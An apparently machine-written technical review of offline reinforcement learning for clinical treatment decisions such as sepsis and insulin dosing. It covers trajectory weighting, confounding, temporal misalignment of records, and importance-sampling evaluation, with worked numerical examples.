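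The results were less impressive with human demonstrations on four robotic-hand tasks. Tuned CQL did better than cloning at hammering (78.1 to 71.0 percent) but worse at opening a door (79.1 to 86.3 percent). The two were about level on the pen task, and neither managed to relocate an object. People make different errors from a script with added noise, so these tasks are probably a better guide to how the methods would perform on hospital records.

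Some forms of cloning use rewards. One trains only on the sequences with the highest returns, and another estimates the value of each action under the behaviour policy and then improves that policy once. On noisy data from seven Atari games, this one-step method did significantly worse than CQL, even though the researchers had tuned it using results from running it in the games. One round of improvement is often not enough when the better actions are rare in the data.

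### Giving better records more weight

Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, keep all the sequences but sample the successful ones more often. This changes the behaviour policy that the data appear to come from. If $G_i$ is the return of sequence $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(G_i/\alpha)}{\sum_j \exp(G_j/\alpha)} ,$$

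where a smaller $\alpha$ favours the best sequences more strongly. Any offline algorithm can then train on the weighted data.

To test this, the researchers mixed random behaviour in simulated walking tasks with 1, 5, 10 or 50 percent much better behaviour. Weighting improved cloning, CQL, implicit Q-learning and a fourth algorithm at every ratio. With 5 to 10 percent good sequences, the algorithms performed about as well as when trained entirely on expert data. On 30 ordinary benchmark data sets, where good sequences are less rare, weighting substantially improved cloning but made little difference to the other three algorithms.

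The same action in the same state can have different results for different patients. The theory assumes that the result is always the same, so in a hospital the weights can distort the estimates. Suppose 100 patients receive treatment A and 80 percent survive, while 900 similar patients receive treatment B and 60 percent survive. With $\alpha = 1/3$, each survivor counts about 20 times as much as a patient who died. In the weighted data, 99 percent of the patients on A survive and 97 percent of those on B, so the difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2. A policy cloned from the weighted data would give A to 13 percent of patients instead of 10 percent. Resampling by action, as Nambiar and colleagues do, avoids this problem because it does not depend on outcomes.

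Hong and colleagues partly correct for this by replacing the return with the difference between the return and what the patient's initial state predicts. A survivor with a predicted survival rate of 95 percent then scores only 0.05, while one with a rate of 40 percent scores 0.6. This prevents patients who were healthier on arrival from dominating the data, but luck during the stay still affects the weights. In control tasks with random effects, CQL did better with either kind of weighting than without, so weighting can still help when outcomes are moderately random.

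Weighting is also less promising when success is common. Hong and colleagues measure the room for improvement by how far returns spread above their average. If a share $p$ of sequences succeeds with a return of 1 and the rest get 0, this measure is $p(1-p)^2$, which is largest at $p = 1/3$. At 90 percent survival, it is 0.009, about a sixteenth of its maximum. Weighting whole stays also doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones within a stay, so a good early decision loses weight if the patient dies after a later mistake.

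### Constraints that vary between states

Clinicians may agree closely on one decision and differ widely on the next. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single constraint strength can then fail in both kinds of state. In the paper's maze, the behaviour policy moves sensibly through narrow corridors but wanders in wide rooms. CQL copied the wandering and got stuck in the rooms when the constraint was strong, and it hit the corridor walls when the constraint was weak.

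Their method changes the distribution of actions that CQL penalises. Half of it is the usual distribution, which favours actions with high estimated values. The other half is

$$\eta(a \mid s) \propto \pi_b(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

the KL-regularised formula with the sign reversed. It picks out actions that are common in the data but have low estimated values.

If the usual distribution gives each of the two treatments in the example a probability of 0.5 and the penalty strength is 0.1, ordinary CQL lowers the value of the better treatment from 0.9 to 0.50 and raises that of the worse one from 0.5 to 0.54, so the policy chooses the worse treatment. With the new distribution and $\lambda = 0.5$, the values are 0.73 and 0.52, and the policy chooses the better treatment. A treatment that nobody received still gets an unlimited deduction, because half of the penalty is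 unchanged.

The method solved the maze in 80 percent of attempts. On larger navigation tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 73 and 53 on data with uneven noise, compared with 55 and 42 for CQL. On data biased towards certain routes, it scored 74 and 45, compared with 73 and 50 for CQL. These are averages over three training runs, and the researchers chose the best version of each policy by testing it, which would be impossible with patients.

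The method uses the estimated values to identify which common actions are poor. If the 0.9 in the example is an overestimate, the method restores a dangerous choice that ordinary CQL would have rejected. It also doesn't correct a bad habit that all the clinicians share, because the data contain no alternative.

When doses are continuous, disagreement among clinicians can also lead a policy to choose a dose that none of them gave. Suppose 40 percent of clinicians give a vasopressor dose of 0.1 and 60 percent give 0.5. A policy that minimises its average squared distance from the recorded doses will choose 0.34. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this constraint conflict. Its method gives more weight to recorded actions near the policy's current choice, then pulls the policy towards the weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest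 total weighted distance to the recorded actions. For a single dose, this is the weighted median. In the example, the target is 0.1 if the policy currently chooses 0.2, and 0.5 if it chooses 0.4.

The method had the highest average score over ten training runs on five of nine simulated robot data sets. Chen and colleagues did not test it on medical data. The method makes the policy follow one group of clinicians instead of a meaningless average, but its weights depend on distance, not on which group's patients did better. Only the value estimates can move the policy from the worse group to the better one. The 25-action sepsis grid avoids the averaging problem because the policy selects one recorded combination.

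### Medical dead-ends

Learning which treatments to avoid may require less data than learning which is best. If many similar patients died after a treatment, that is a reason to avoid it, even if nobody knows the best alternative. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this idea. It defines a dead-end as a state from which death is certain whatever clinicians do.

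The method learns two undiscounted value functions. For $Q_D$, death gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives 0. With exact values, $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of death that any later treatment could achieve after action $a$. For $Q_R$, recovery gives a reward of +1 and everything else gives 0, so $Q_R(s,a)$ is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, exact values satisfy $Q_R = 1 + Q_D$, so the second function can be used to check for errors in the first.

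The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If treatment $a$ leads to a dead-end or to immediate death with a probability of at least $p$, the policy may choose it with a probability of at most $1-p$. A treatment with an 80 percent chance of such a result may go to at most 20 percent of patients. A policy meets this condition if

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

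This is because $-Q_D(s,a)$ includes the probability of a dead-end or immediate death, plus the probability of dying later despite the best care. So $-Q_D(s,a)$ is at least $p$, and $1 + Q_D(s,a)$ is at most $1-p$.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, using the 25-action grid. They red-flagged a treatment if $Q_D$ was below −0.25 or if $Q_R$, from the other network, was below 0.75. To flag states, they used the median value over all 25 treatments rather than the maximum, which would be more sensitive to extrapolation error.

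The 20 percent of patients held out for testing included 282 who died and 2,660 who survived. The method flagged more than 12 percent of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. If these rates applied to one treatment per patient, about 34 flags would concern patients who died and 16 would concern survivors. Red flags lasting more than eight hours occurred in 32.6 percent of the patients who died and 0.5 percent of survivors.

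These results show that the flags predict death, but it is harder to establish that the treatments caused it. The researchers compared 74 patients who died with 77 who survived, all with enough records before and after their first flag. The two groups had similar estimated values and SOFA scores before the flag and diverged afterwards. According to the paper, this rules out an inherent difference between the groups, but patients with similar values and scores could still differ in ways the records don't capture.

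The treatments clinicians gave also had lower estimated values than the five highest-rated ones. The paper presents this gap as a sign that better treatments were available, but estimation error would produce some gap even if all 25 treatments were equally good. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the fifth-highest of the 25 estimates would be about 0.9 standard deviations too high on average.

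Overestimation is especially dangerous here because it hides risk. If the lowest achievable probability of death after a treatment is 60 percent, $Q_D$ should be −0.6. But if the network assigns −0.1 to an unrecorded follow-up treatment, the maximum in the training target selects that value, and the first treatment isn't flagged. The same error raises $Q_R$, so the second network may also fail to flag the treatment. Fatemi and colleagues trained both networks with Double DQN. They acknowledge that extrapolation is likely and suggest replacing Double DQN with a newer offline method.

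Their sampling pushes the estimates in the other direction. Two of every 64 training examples were extra copies of the final step before a death. If stays averaged 13 steps, those final steps would appear about five times as often as other steps. A treatment followed by immediate death in 10 percent of patients would then seem to carry a risk of about 37 percent. The thresholds can still separate high-risk from low-risk patients, but the values are no longer reliable probabilities. The researchers did not test the flags at another hospital or ask clinicians to judge them.

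### Using clinicians' judgement where it is reliable

SPIBB keeps the clinicians' choice where records are scarce. A related approach would follow clinicians more closely where there is reason to trust their decisions. One simple way to do this is to mix two values in the training target:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \Big[c(s')\, Q(s', a'_{\text{clin}}) + \big(1 - c(s')\big) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

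Here $a'_{\text{clin}}$ is the treatment the clinician gave at the next step, and $c(s')$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures trust in clinicians in state $s'$. Setting $c(s')$ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, while setting it to 1 gives the value of continuing as clinicians did, so the target never uses an unrecorded treatment.

In the original dose example, the clinician gives dose 2, which has a value of 0.5, while the untried dose 4 has an inflated estimate of 0.9. With $c = 0.8$, the target before discounting is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.58$, much closer to the correct 0.5 than 0.9 is. But the target is also 0.58 if the 0.9 is correct and the clinician made a mistake, so the mixture helps only if $c$ is high in the states where the clinician chose well.

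Evidence from outside the records is a better basis for choosing $c$ than patient outcomes or agreement between clinicians. Most mildly ill patients survive, so clinicians will seem reliable with them even if their treatment makes no difference. Agreement between clinicians may come from good evidence or from a shared habit. A randomised trial or an established safety rule, such as avoiding metformin in severe kidney disease, can justify following clinicians in particular cases. But such evidence is often missing for the decisions that make reinforcement learning attractive, such as the balance between fluids and vasopressors.

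### Who is wrong when a policy and a clinician disagree

A policy's disagreements with clinicians aren't necessarily clinical errors, and the rate of disagreement doesn't show whether the policy's decisions are better. In *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) ask whether apparent gains over current practice reflect better decisions or a complex imitation of flawed records.

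Suppose there are two treatments, one of which is right for each patient, and clinicians choose correctly 80 percent of the time. The following results assume that the policy's errors are independent of the clinicians'.

| Policy's accuracy | Concordance | Policy is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 27% |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
| 90% | 74% | 69% |

Interpreting a disagreement between the policy and a clinician requires knowing how accurate the policy is, which is what the evaluation is meant to determine. Their errors are not independent, because the policy learned from clinicians' records. If clinicians habitually choose the wrong treatment, the policy may choose it too, and their agreement will count as a success in a measure of concordance. Also, some decisions that look like mistakes were made for good reasons that nobody recorded.

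## Missing reasons and misdated treatments in the records

A doctor may start a vasopressor because the patient's skin is cold and mottled, but record only the drug. An algorithm then compares the outcomes of two patients with the same blood pressure, one treated and one not, as if the drug had been assigned at random. The errors this causes in estimated value affect common treatments as much as rare ones, so restricting the policy to recorded actions doesn't remove them, and neither does pessimism about actions with few examples. Other errors arise when the reason is recorded but the training data place it at the wrong time.

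### A helpful drug that looks harmful

Confounding occurs when a cause of both the treatment and the outcome is missing from the recorded state. In this constructed example, 1,000 patients share one recorded state, but half are sicker in a way nobody recorded. Clinicians can see the difference at the bedside and give vasopressors mostly to the sicker half.

| Patients | Number | Treated | Survival with vasopressor | Survival without |
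|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 500 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| Others | 500 | 100 | 92% | 90% |

The drug helps both groups. The algorithm can't tell the groups apart, however, and sees only these survival rates:

$$\text{treated: } \frac{400 \times 0.50 + 100 \times 0.92}{500} = 58.4\%, \qquad \text{untreated: } \frac{100 \times 0.40 + 400 \times 0.90}{500} = 80\% .$$

If every patient received the drug, 71 percent would survive, compared with 65 percent if nobody did. In the records, however, the drug seems to lower survival by 21.6 percentage points. A policy that withholds it therefore has an estimated survival rate of 80 percent, which is 15 points too high, and does worse than the clinicians, whose patients survived in 69.2 percent of cases. A policy cloned from the clinicians' decisions would also do slightly worse than they did, at 68 percent, because it would treat a random half of the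 patients instead of choosing the ones who benefit most.

The protections against rare actions do not help here because each option has 500 records. Both options pass any BCQ threshold below 1, and CQL with a uniform $\mu$ deducts nothing from either. A penalty of $1/\sqrt{N}$ lowers both estimates by 0.045, leaving their order unchanged. A million patients would only make the estimates of the same two misleading rates more precise. Bootstrapping would then carry the excess back to earlier decisions.

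Confounding can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. If clinicians withheld vasopressors from patients they thought were beyond help, the untreated group would contain more deaths that the drug could not have prevented.

### A bias against aggressive treatment

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found this kind of bias in policies learned from MIMIC-III. Healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so if they share a state with sicker patients who respond differently, the algorithm recommends too little treatment. Some of the missing information was in the records, but the researchers' state definitions could discard it.

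The study used k-means clustering, which groups similar sets of measurements, to sort patient measurements from 21,189 intensive care stays into 200 states. Clustering on the ordinary measurements often put patients with septic shock in the same states as patients without it. In the 15 states with the most septic shock, the median vasopressor dose was much higher for patients in shock than for the others. Clinicians were evidently using information that the states left out.

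To remedy this, the researchers applied canonical correlation analysis before clustering. This method finds weighted combinations of the measurements that correlate as strongly as possible with treatments, clinical condition and outcomes. Patients with and without shock then fell into separate states more often, and those who still shared a state received more similar doses. In the constructed example, the equivalent would be finding that lactate separates the two halves. The algorithm would then compare 50 with 40 percent in one half and 92 with 90 percent in the other, and would treat everyone.

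More uniform states are an improvement, but some confounding probably remained. Even with the new states, a policy that always gave the least fluid and no vasopressor had about the same estimated value as the clinicians' policy, which is hard to believe for a group that includes patients in septic shock. The learned policy was only partly cautious. It gave the largest fluid volumes to patients in shock more often than clinicians did, but it gave the highest vasopressor doses less often.

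The study also computed confidence bounds by repeating its estimates on resampled data. With a reward for survival alone, it rejected 69.9 percent of the clinicians' actions as worse than the policy's choice, at 99 percent confidence. These bounds account for chance variation but not confounding. In the constructed example, vasopressors help every patient, yet the same procedure would reject them with high confidence.

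### Checking whether treated patients are comparable

In a large randomised trial, treated and untreated patients have similar average age, blood pressure and other characteristics. Researchers using records try to recreate this balance by weighting. They estimate the propensity, which is the probability of the treatment a patient received given the patient's state, and weight each patient in proportion to the inverse of that probability.

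If the severity in the constructed example were known, each treated patient from the sicker half would get a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and each from the other half $1/0.2 = 5$. The 400 treated patients from the sicker half and the 100 from the other half would then count as 500 patients per half, and their weighted survival rate would be the correct 71 percent. A covariate balance check tests whether such weights make the groups' average measurements agree.

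Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the usual sepsis task, with up to 18 steps per patient. They cite six studies of sepsis or ventilation, including those by Kaushik and colleagues and Kondrup and colleagues, and report that none of them considered such diagnostics. The earlier sepsis studies with continuous states had no propensity models to check, so Spear and colleagues trained their own. For each measurement, they compared patients who had received two different sequences of treatment, $a$ and $a'$, using

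$$\frac{|\hat\mu_a - \hat\mu_{a'}|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_a^2/n + \hat\sigma_{a'}^2/n}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the weighted average, $\hat\sigma^2$ its variance between patients and $n$ the number of patients. They looked for a value below 0.25, a threshold from earlier work, and for better balance with the weights than without them.

The results failed the first test. On the second, the weights improved balance for only the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data. When the actions were limited to the five fluid levels, the improvement lasted four steps in the test data. Shortening the patient histories sometimes extended the improvement by a step.

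One reason is that the weight for a sequence is 1 divided by the product of all its step probabilities. If each recorded action had a probability of 0.3, the weight after 18 steps would be about 2.6 billion. Some of the variances were too large for the computer to represent. Researchers usually control such weights by capping them or dividing them by their average. Spear and colleagues show that both methods gave a misleading appearance of improved balance throughout. Once every weight has reached the cap, all patients count equally, so the comparison is the same as an unweighted one.

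They offer two possible explanations for these results. Either the sepsis studies have confounding or badly specified models, or the existing diagnostics are too variable to assess such long sequences. They conclude that in either case, nobody can call the existing studies statistically robust.

The test itself also has two problems. Its formula divides by the standard error instead of the patients' standard deviation, which makes the values larger. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the 0.25 threshold without a rigorous basis. With perfect balance and normally distributed errors, chance alone would produce an average value of about 0.8, so exceeding the threshold is weak evidence of confounding.

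The other problem is that treatments change later measurements. If fluid raises blood pressure, patients who received it at step 1 should have higher pressure at step 2 than those who didn't, even with correct weights and no confounding. An imbalance after the first step may therefore partly reflect the treatment's effect. A better comparison would be between patients who had the same earlier treatments and differ only in the current one.

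Good balance wouldn't rule out confounding either. Spear and colleagues call balance necessary but not sufficient. All 1,000 patients in the constructed example have the same recorded state, so the treated and untreated groups match exactly on it, but the estimated effect of the drug is still wrong.

### What the records cannot settle

*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) shows, for a single decision, when records can determine a policy's value even though a hidden factor affects treatment. The condition depends on the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing an action to the clinicians' probability of choosing it. If a record merges several kinds of patient, the data determine the policy's value, whatever the outcomes, only if each action's ratio is the same for all of them. In the constructed example, a policy of treating everyone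 has a ratio of 1.25 for the sicker half and 5 for the others, so the records don't determine its value, and adding more patients with the same incomplete records would not help.

It is still possible to put limits on the answer. Suppose researchers somehow knew that half of the patients were sicker and that clinicians treated 80 and 20 percent of the two halves. The records show that 292 of the 1,000 patients were treated and survived. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the survival rates with treatment in the sicker and healthier halves, then

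$$0.4\,q_1 + 0.1\,q_2 = 0.292, \qquad \text{survival if everyone is treated} = \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2}.$$

Letting $q_2$ range from 0 to 1 gives a survival rate between 36.5 and 74 percent if everyone is treated. The same calculation gives between 50 and 87.5 percent if nobody is treated. Because the ranges overlap, the data can't show which policy is better without further medical knowledge, such as knowing that the drug never harms the sicker patients.

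### Penalising possible confounding

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, turn this ambiguity into a penalty. They define a compatible world as a complete explanation of the records, including the hidden factor, how clinicians responded to it and how it affected outcomes. Two such worlds would produce exactly the constructed records. In one, severity is hidden as described and the drug helps. In the other, nothing is hidden, clinicians treated half of the patients at random, and the drug actually lowers survival from 80 to 58.4 percent.

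The paper separates the uncertainty about an action value into three parts. With $w$ for the world and $\theta$ for the parameters of the value model in that world,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid \theta, w)\big]}_{\text{chance in outcomes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \theta, w])\big]}_{\text{limited data}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid w]\big)}_{\text{disagreement between worlds}} .$$

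More records shrink the middle term. The last term, which Pace and colleagues call delphic uncertainty, remains even with infinite data. The method estimates it and uses it as follows:

1. Train several models of the records, each with its own hidden variable. A network infers this variable from a patient's whole history, and two others use it to predict the clinicians' actions and the resulting values. The models have different structures and different starting assumptions about the hidden variable.
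2. Use each model to estimate the values of the current learned policy.
3. Calculate the variance $u(s,a)$ of these estimates across the models.
4. Subtract $\lambda\,u(s,a)$ from the training target, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Pace and colleagues added this penalty to CQL and report better results on a sepsis benchmark and on hospital records. The penalty is most useful when the worlds agree about an alternative, but in the constructed example they disagree about both options. If the worlds are weighted equally, the variance is $0.075^2 \approx 0.0056$ for withholding the drug (65 or 80 percent survival) and $0.063^2 \approx 0.0040$ for giving it (71 or 58.4 percent). Starting from the misleading rates in the records, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 130 before the policy preferred the drug, and much smaller values would reduce the policy's confidence without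 correcting its choice.

The method assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout a patient's stay. This is reasonable for long-term frailty or social circumstances, but not for an unrecorded bleed that starts on the second day. The method also tests only some of the compatible worlds, and the true one may not be among them. If all the models make similar assumptions, they may agree on a wrong value, as the critics did for dose 4.

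According to the paper, the models should agree when there is no confounding. That can't follow from the records alone, because the paper's example has two worlds with identical data, one with confounding and one without. The penalty therefore measures how much confounding could matter in the worlds the researchers tried, but it can't show how much confounding there was.

### States measured after the treatment

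A data set can contain every relevant measurement and still fail to show which ones the clinician had seen when choosing a treatment. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 from 8:00 to 9:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is 75 until noon. A four-hour summary records an average pressure of 70 and the action "vasopressor", so in the training data the doctor appears to have treated a patient whose pressure was already 70. The average includes three hours of the drug's effect, which the doctor could not have known when starting it.

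Temporal misalignment occurs when a state that summarises a whole time window, and so is complete only at the end, is paired with an action that had to be chosen at the beginning. Shengpu Tang, who also led the work on factored actions, and his colleagues studied this mistake in *Off by a Beat* (2026). According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80 percent of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment had made it, including some of their own.

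The fix is to shift the action index back by one step, so that each state is paired with the treatment in the following window. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use this arrangement. For four-hour windows starting at 8:00, the two versions are:

| Arrangement | Measurements in the state | Treatment in the action | Measurements in the next state |
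|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 8:00–12:00 | 8:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 |
| Shifted | 8:00–12:00 | 12:00–16:00 | 12:00–16:00 |

In simulations based on clinical data, the misaligned policies gave too much or too little treatment in nearly half of the patient states and left mortality unchanged. Correcting the alignment lowered simulated mortality by 8 to 10 percent. The size of the benefit for real patients depends on how well the simulation represents them. More generally, testing on misaligned data does not reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same information from the future as the training data.

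Unlike the confounding in the vasopressor example, this error can arise even if clinicians recorded every reason for their decisions, and researchers can correct it without collecting new data.

### Reasons that appear after the treatment

The shifted arrangement also has a weakness. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 13:00 and raises the insulin dose at 13:14, both within the window from 12:00 to 16:00. The shifted data pair the insulin with measurements from before noon and place the high reading in the next state, so the reading that prompted the extra insulin looks like its result.

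Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) call this causal inversion in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. It results from temporal resampling, which converts irregular records into equal time steps. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had resampled their data this way, and only one explicitly modelled irregular times between decisions.

To measure the distortion, Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin. They paired glucose readings with the insulin changes that followed. In 39,342 pairs, a high reading preceded an increase in insulin, with a median delay of 14 minutes. In 2,049, a low reading preceded a reduction or stop, with a median delay of 8 minutes. When they divided the records into windows of one to four hours using the shifted arrangement, more than 70 percent of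 the pairs fell into the same window and were therefore inverted. Longer windows inverted more pairs.

A high share is expected with such short delays. If a reading occurs at a random time in a one-hour window and the response follows 14 minutes later, the probability that both fall in the same window is $46/60$, or 77 percent. For a four-hour window, the probability is $226/240$, or 94 percent. Shorter windows therefore reduce the problem, but they remove it only if they are shorter than the usual delay.

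Resampling also hides events. Glucose readings of 3.0 and 9.0 millimoles per litre average 6.0, which is normal, although the first is dangerously low. Several dose changes in one window become a single action, so the algorithm can't learn which one helped.

### A simulated trial of resampling

To test how such distortions affect a policy, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for some animal studies. They trained an online agent on 18 virtual patients and used a moderately good version of it as the "clinician". This clinician generated 10 million steps of 10 minutes each, and each of its decisions lasted a random time between 10 minutes and two hours.

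The researchers then trained policies on four versions of these data, using behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and CQL. One version kept the original decision times and used the semi-Markov approach from the warfarin study. Another treated every 10-minute step as a separate decision, and the other two used windows of two and four hours. The researchers tested the policies on six virtual patients who were not in the training data.

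Implicit Q-learning and CQL did best with the original times and clearly beat the simulated clinician. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than the policies trained on the original data. The 10-minute version gave intermediate results. It had no inverted pairs, but the policies were trained as if the dose could be changed every 10 minutes.

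The retrospective estimates did not reveal the damage from longer windows. FQE was fairly accurate for the original and 10-minute data, but on the two-hour and four-hour data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. This kind of overestimation can occur even when the data include enough examples of an action, because the evaluation learned from the same false sequence of events as the policy and so repeated its error.

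The trial shows that resampling can do serious harm, but it doesn't isolate inversion as the cause. The policies trained on four-hour steps were tested on decisions 10 minutes to two hours apart, so some of the loss may come from that mismatch. The simulator also chose the time between decisions at random. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit how far the results apply to hospitals, where clinicians tend to act sooner when a patient gets worse. The time until the next decision can therefore reflect the patient's condition, and a model that records the times correctly can still fail to account for why they vary.

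### Choosing the length of a step

The four-hour step in sepsis research is mostly a convention. Sun and Tang list 13 earlier studies, 10 of which used only four-hour steps. They divided the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays into steps of one, two, four and eight hours and trained discrete BCQ on each version. They scaled the fluid levels to the step length, so 500 millilitres in one hour and 2,000 in four hours belonged to the same level.

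The policies are difficult to compare fairly because each step length produces a different test set, so Sun and Tang tested every policy on all four. If a policy had longer steps than the test data, they repeated its action over the shorter steps. If it had shorter steps, they repeated its first action and converted the total to the longer step.

The table gives results for policies that used a fixed model of the clinicians' behaviour, based on similar recorded patients. The scores are estimated survival in percent, and the clinicians' score was 94.1. The effective number of patients is how many of the roughly 2,750 test patients the estimate is really based on.

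| Policy's step | Score, one-hour test data | Effective patients | Score, four-hour test data | Effective patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall, but the support for this is modest. On the one-hour data, the four-hour policy had the highest score but the fewest effective patients, and the confidence intervals of all four policies overlapped. On the four-hour data, the scores were almost equal. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder because they give the policy more chances to depart from what clinicians did. An 80-hour record contains 80 one-hour decisions but only 20 four-hour ones.

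These tests can't measure the effect of causal inversion, because the test records went through the same kind of resampling as the training records. The ranking also changed when BCQ used a neural network to model the clinicians. The eight-hour policy then scored highest on the two-hour data, at 96.9, but that estimate was based on the equivalent of about two patients.

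## Testing a learned policy before patients receive it

Researchers can't validate a policy with its own Q-values, because those values contain the errors that led to its choices. In the dose example, the network would also assign dose 4 a value of 0.9 for new patients, although the true value is −0.6. Researchers therefore need another way to estimate how well a policy would perform.

Researchers usually test a learned policy with off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from records collected under a different policy. This puts no patient at risk, and most published claims that a learned policy would beat clinicians depend on it.

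### Reweighting recorded outcomes

Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment agreed with the new policy. Let $\tau$ be a complete stay of $H$ steps. Under a policy $\pi$, its probability is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Under the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$, the expression is the same except that $\pi_b$ replaces $\pi$. Dividing one by the other cancels the first state and all the transition probabilities, so nobody needs a model of how patients respond:

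$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

If $G(\tau)$ is the return of the stay, the new policy's value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] = \sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\rho(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\rho\, G].$$

This holds only if clinicians sometimes gave each treatment that the policy would give. If they gave a dose to 20 percent of similar patients and the policy always gives it, each patient who received it has a weight of 5 and the others have a weight of 0.

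Over many steps the weights vary enormously, so most clinical studies that use this approach divide by their sum. The result is weighted importance sampling:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}.$$

This estimate is biased in small samples but converges to the true value as the number of patients grows. It is a weighted average of real outcomes, so it cannot exceed the best return in the data, but it can still be far too high.

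How far to trust it depends on how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose the returns are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, and treat the weights as fixed. The variance of $\hat V$ is then $\sigma^2 \sum_i \rho_i^2 / (\sum_i \rho_i)^2$. An ordinary average over $n$ patients has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the two are equal when

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}.$$

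The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the patients' weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. If 100 patients each have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, it is $200^2/10{,}100$, or about 4, although the data contain 101 patients.

### How softening changes the score

Suppose a learned policy always gives one treatment per state, and clinicians chose that treatment 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the probability that an 18-step stay matches the policy throughout is

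$$0.3^{18} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about 4 in 10 billion. Among 3,000 test patients there will almost certainly be no match, and the estimate is 0 divided by 0. Gottesman and colleagues warned about this shortage of matching histories in 2018.

Researchers usually get round it by softening the policy, which means giving some probability to other treatments. One way is to follow the clinicians' policy a share $\epsilon$ of the time and the learned policy otherwise. At each step, the ratio is then $(1-\epsilon)/0.3 + \epsilon$ for a match and $\epsilon$ for a mismatch. Its average is 1 and its average square is $1 + \tfrac{7}{3}(1-\epsilon)^2$, so for $N$ stays

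$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{\left(1 + \tfrac{7}{3}(1-\epsilon)^2\right)^{18}} .$$

The table applies this formula to 3,000 stays.

| Share of clinicians' policy in the mixture | How often the mixture gives the recommended treatment | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | no match expected |
| 50% | 65% | about 1 |
| 70% | 51% | 97 |
| 80% | 44% | 602 |
| 90% | 37% | 1,981 |

The score with an effective sample size of 602 belongs to a policy that gives the recommended treatment at 44 percent of steps, compared with 30 percent for clinicians. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a hospital that followed the recommendations every time.

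Small effective samples also tend to make a policy look better than it is when most patients survive. With 90 percent survival, five equally weighted patients will all survive 59 percent of the time, and the policy will appear to save everyone.

### How doing nothing can score well

A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a sound estimate. In a constructed example, 900 mildly ill patients receive no vasopressor, and 97 percent survive. Another 100 severely ill patients all receive one, and 60 percent survive. Overall survival under the clinicians' decisions is 93.3 percent.

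A policy that never gives the drug agrees with the records of all 900 mildly ill patients, who each get a weight of 1. The severely ill patients get a weight of 0, so the average excludes them. Weighted importance sampling therefore estimates survival at 97 percent, with an effective sample size of 900. If every severely ill patient would die without the drug, the policy's true survival rate is 87.3 percent.

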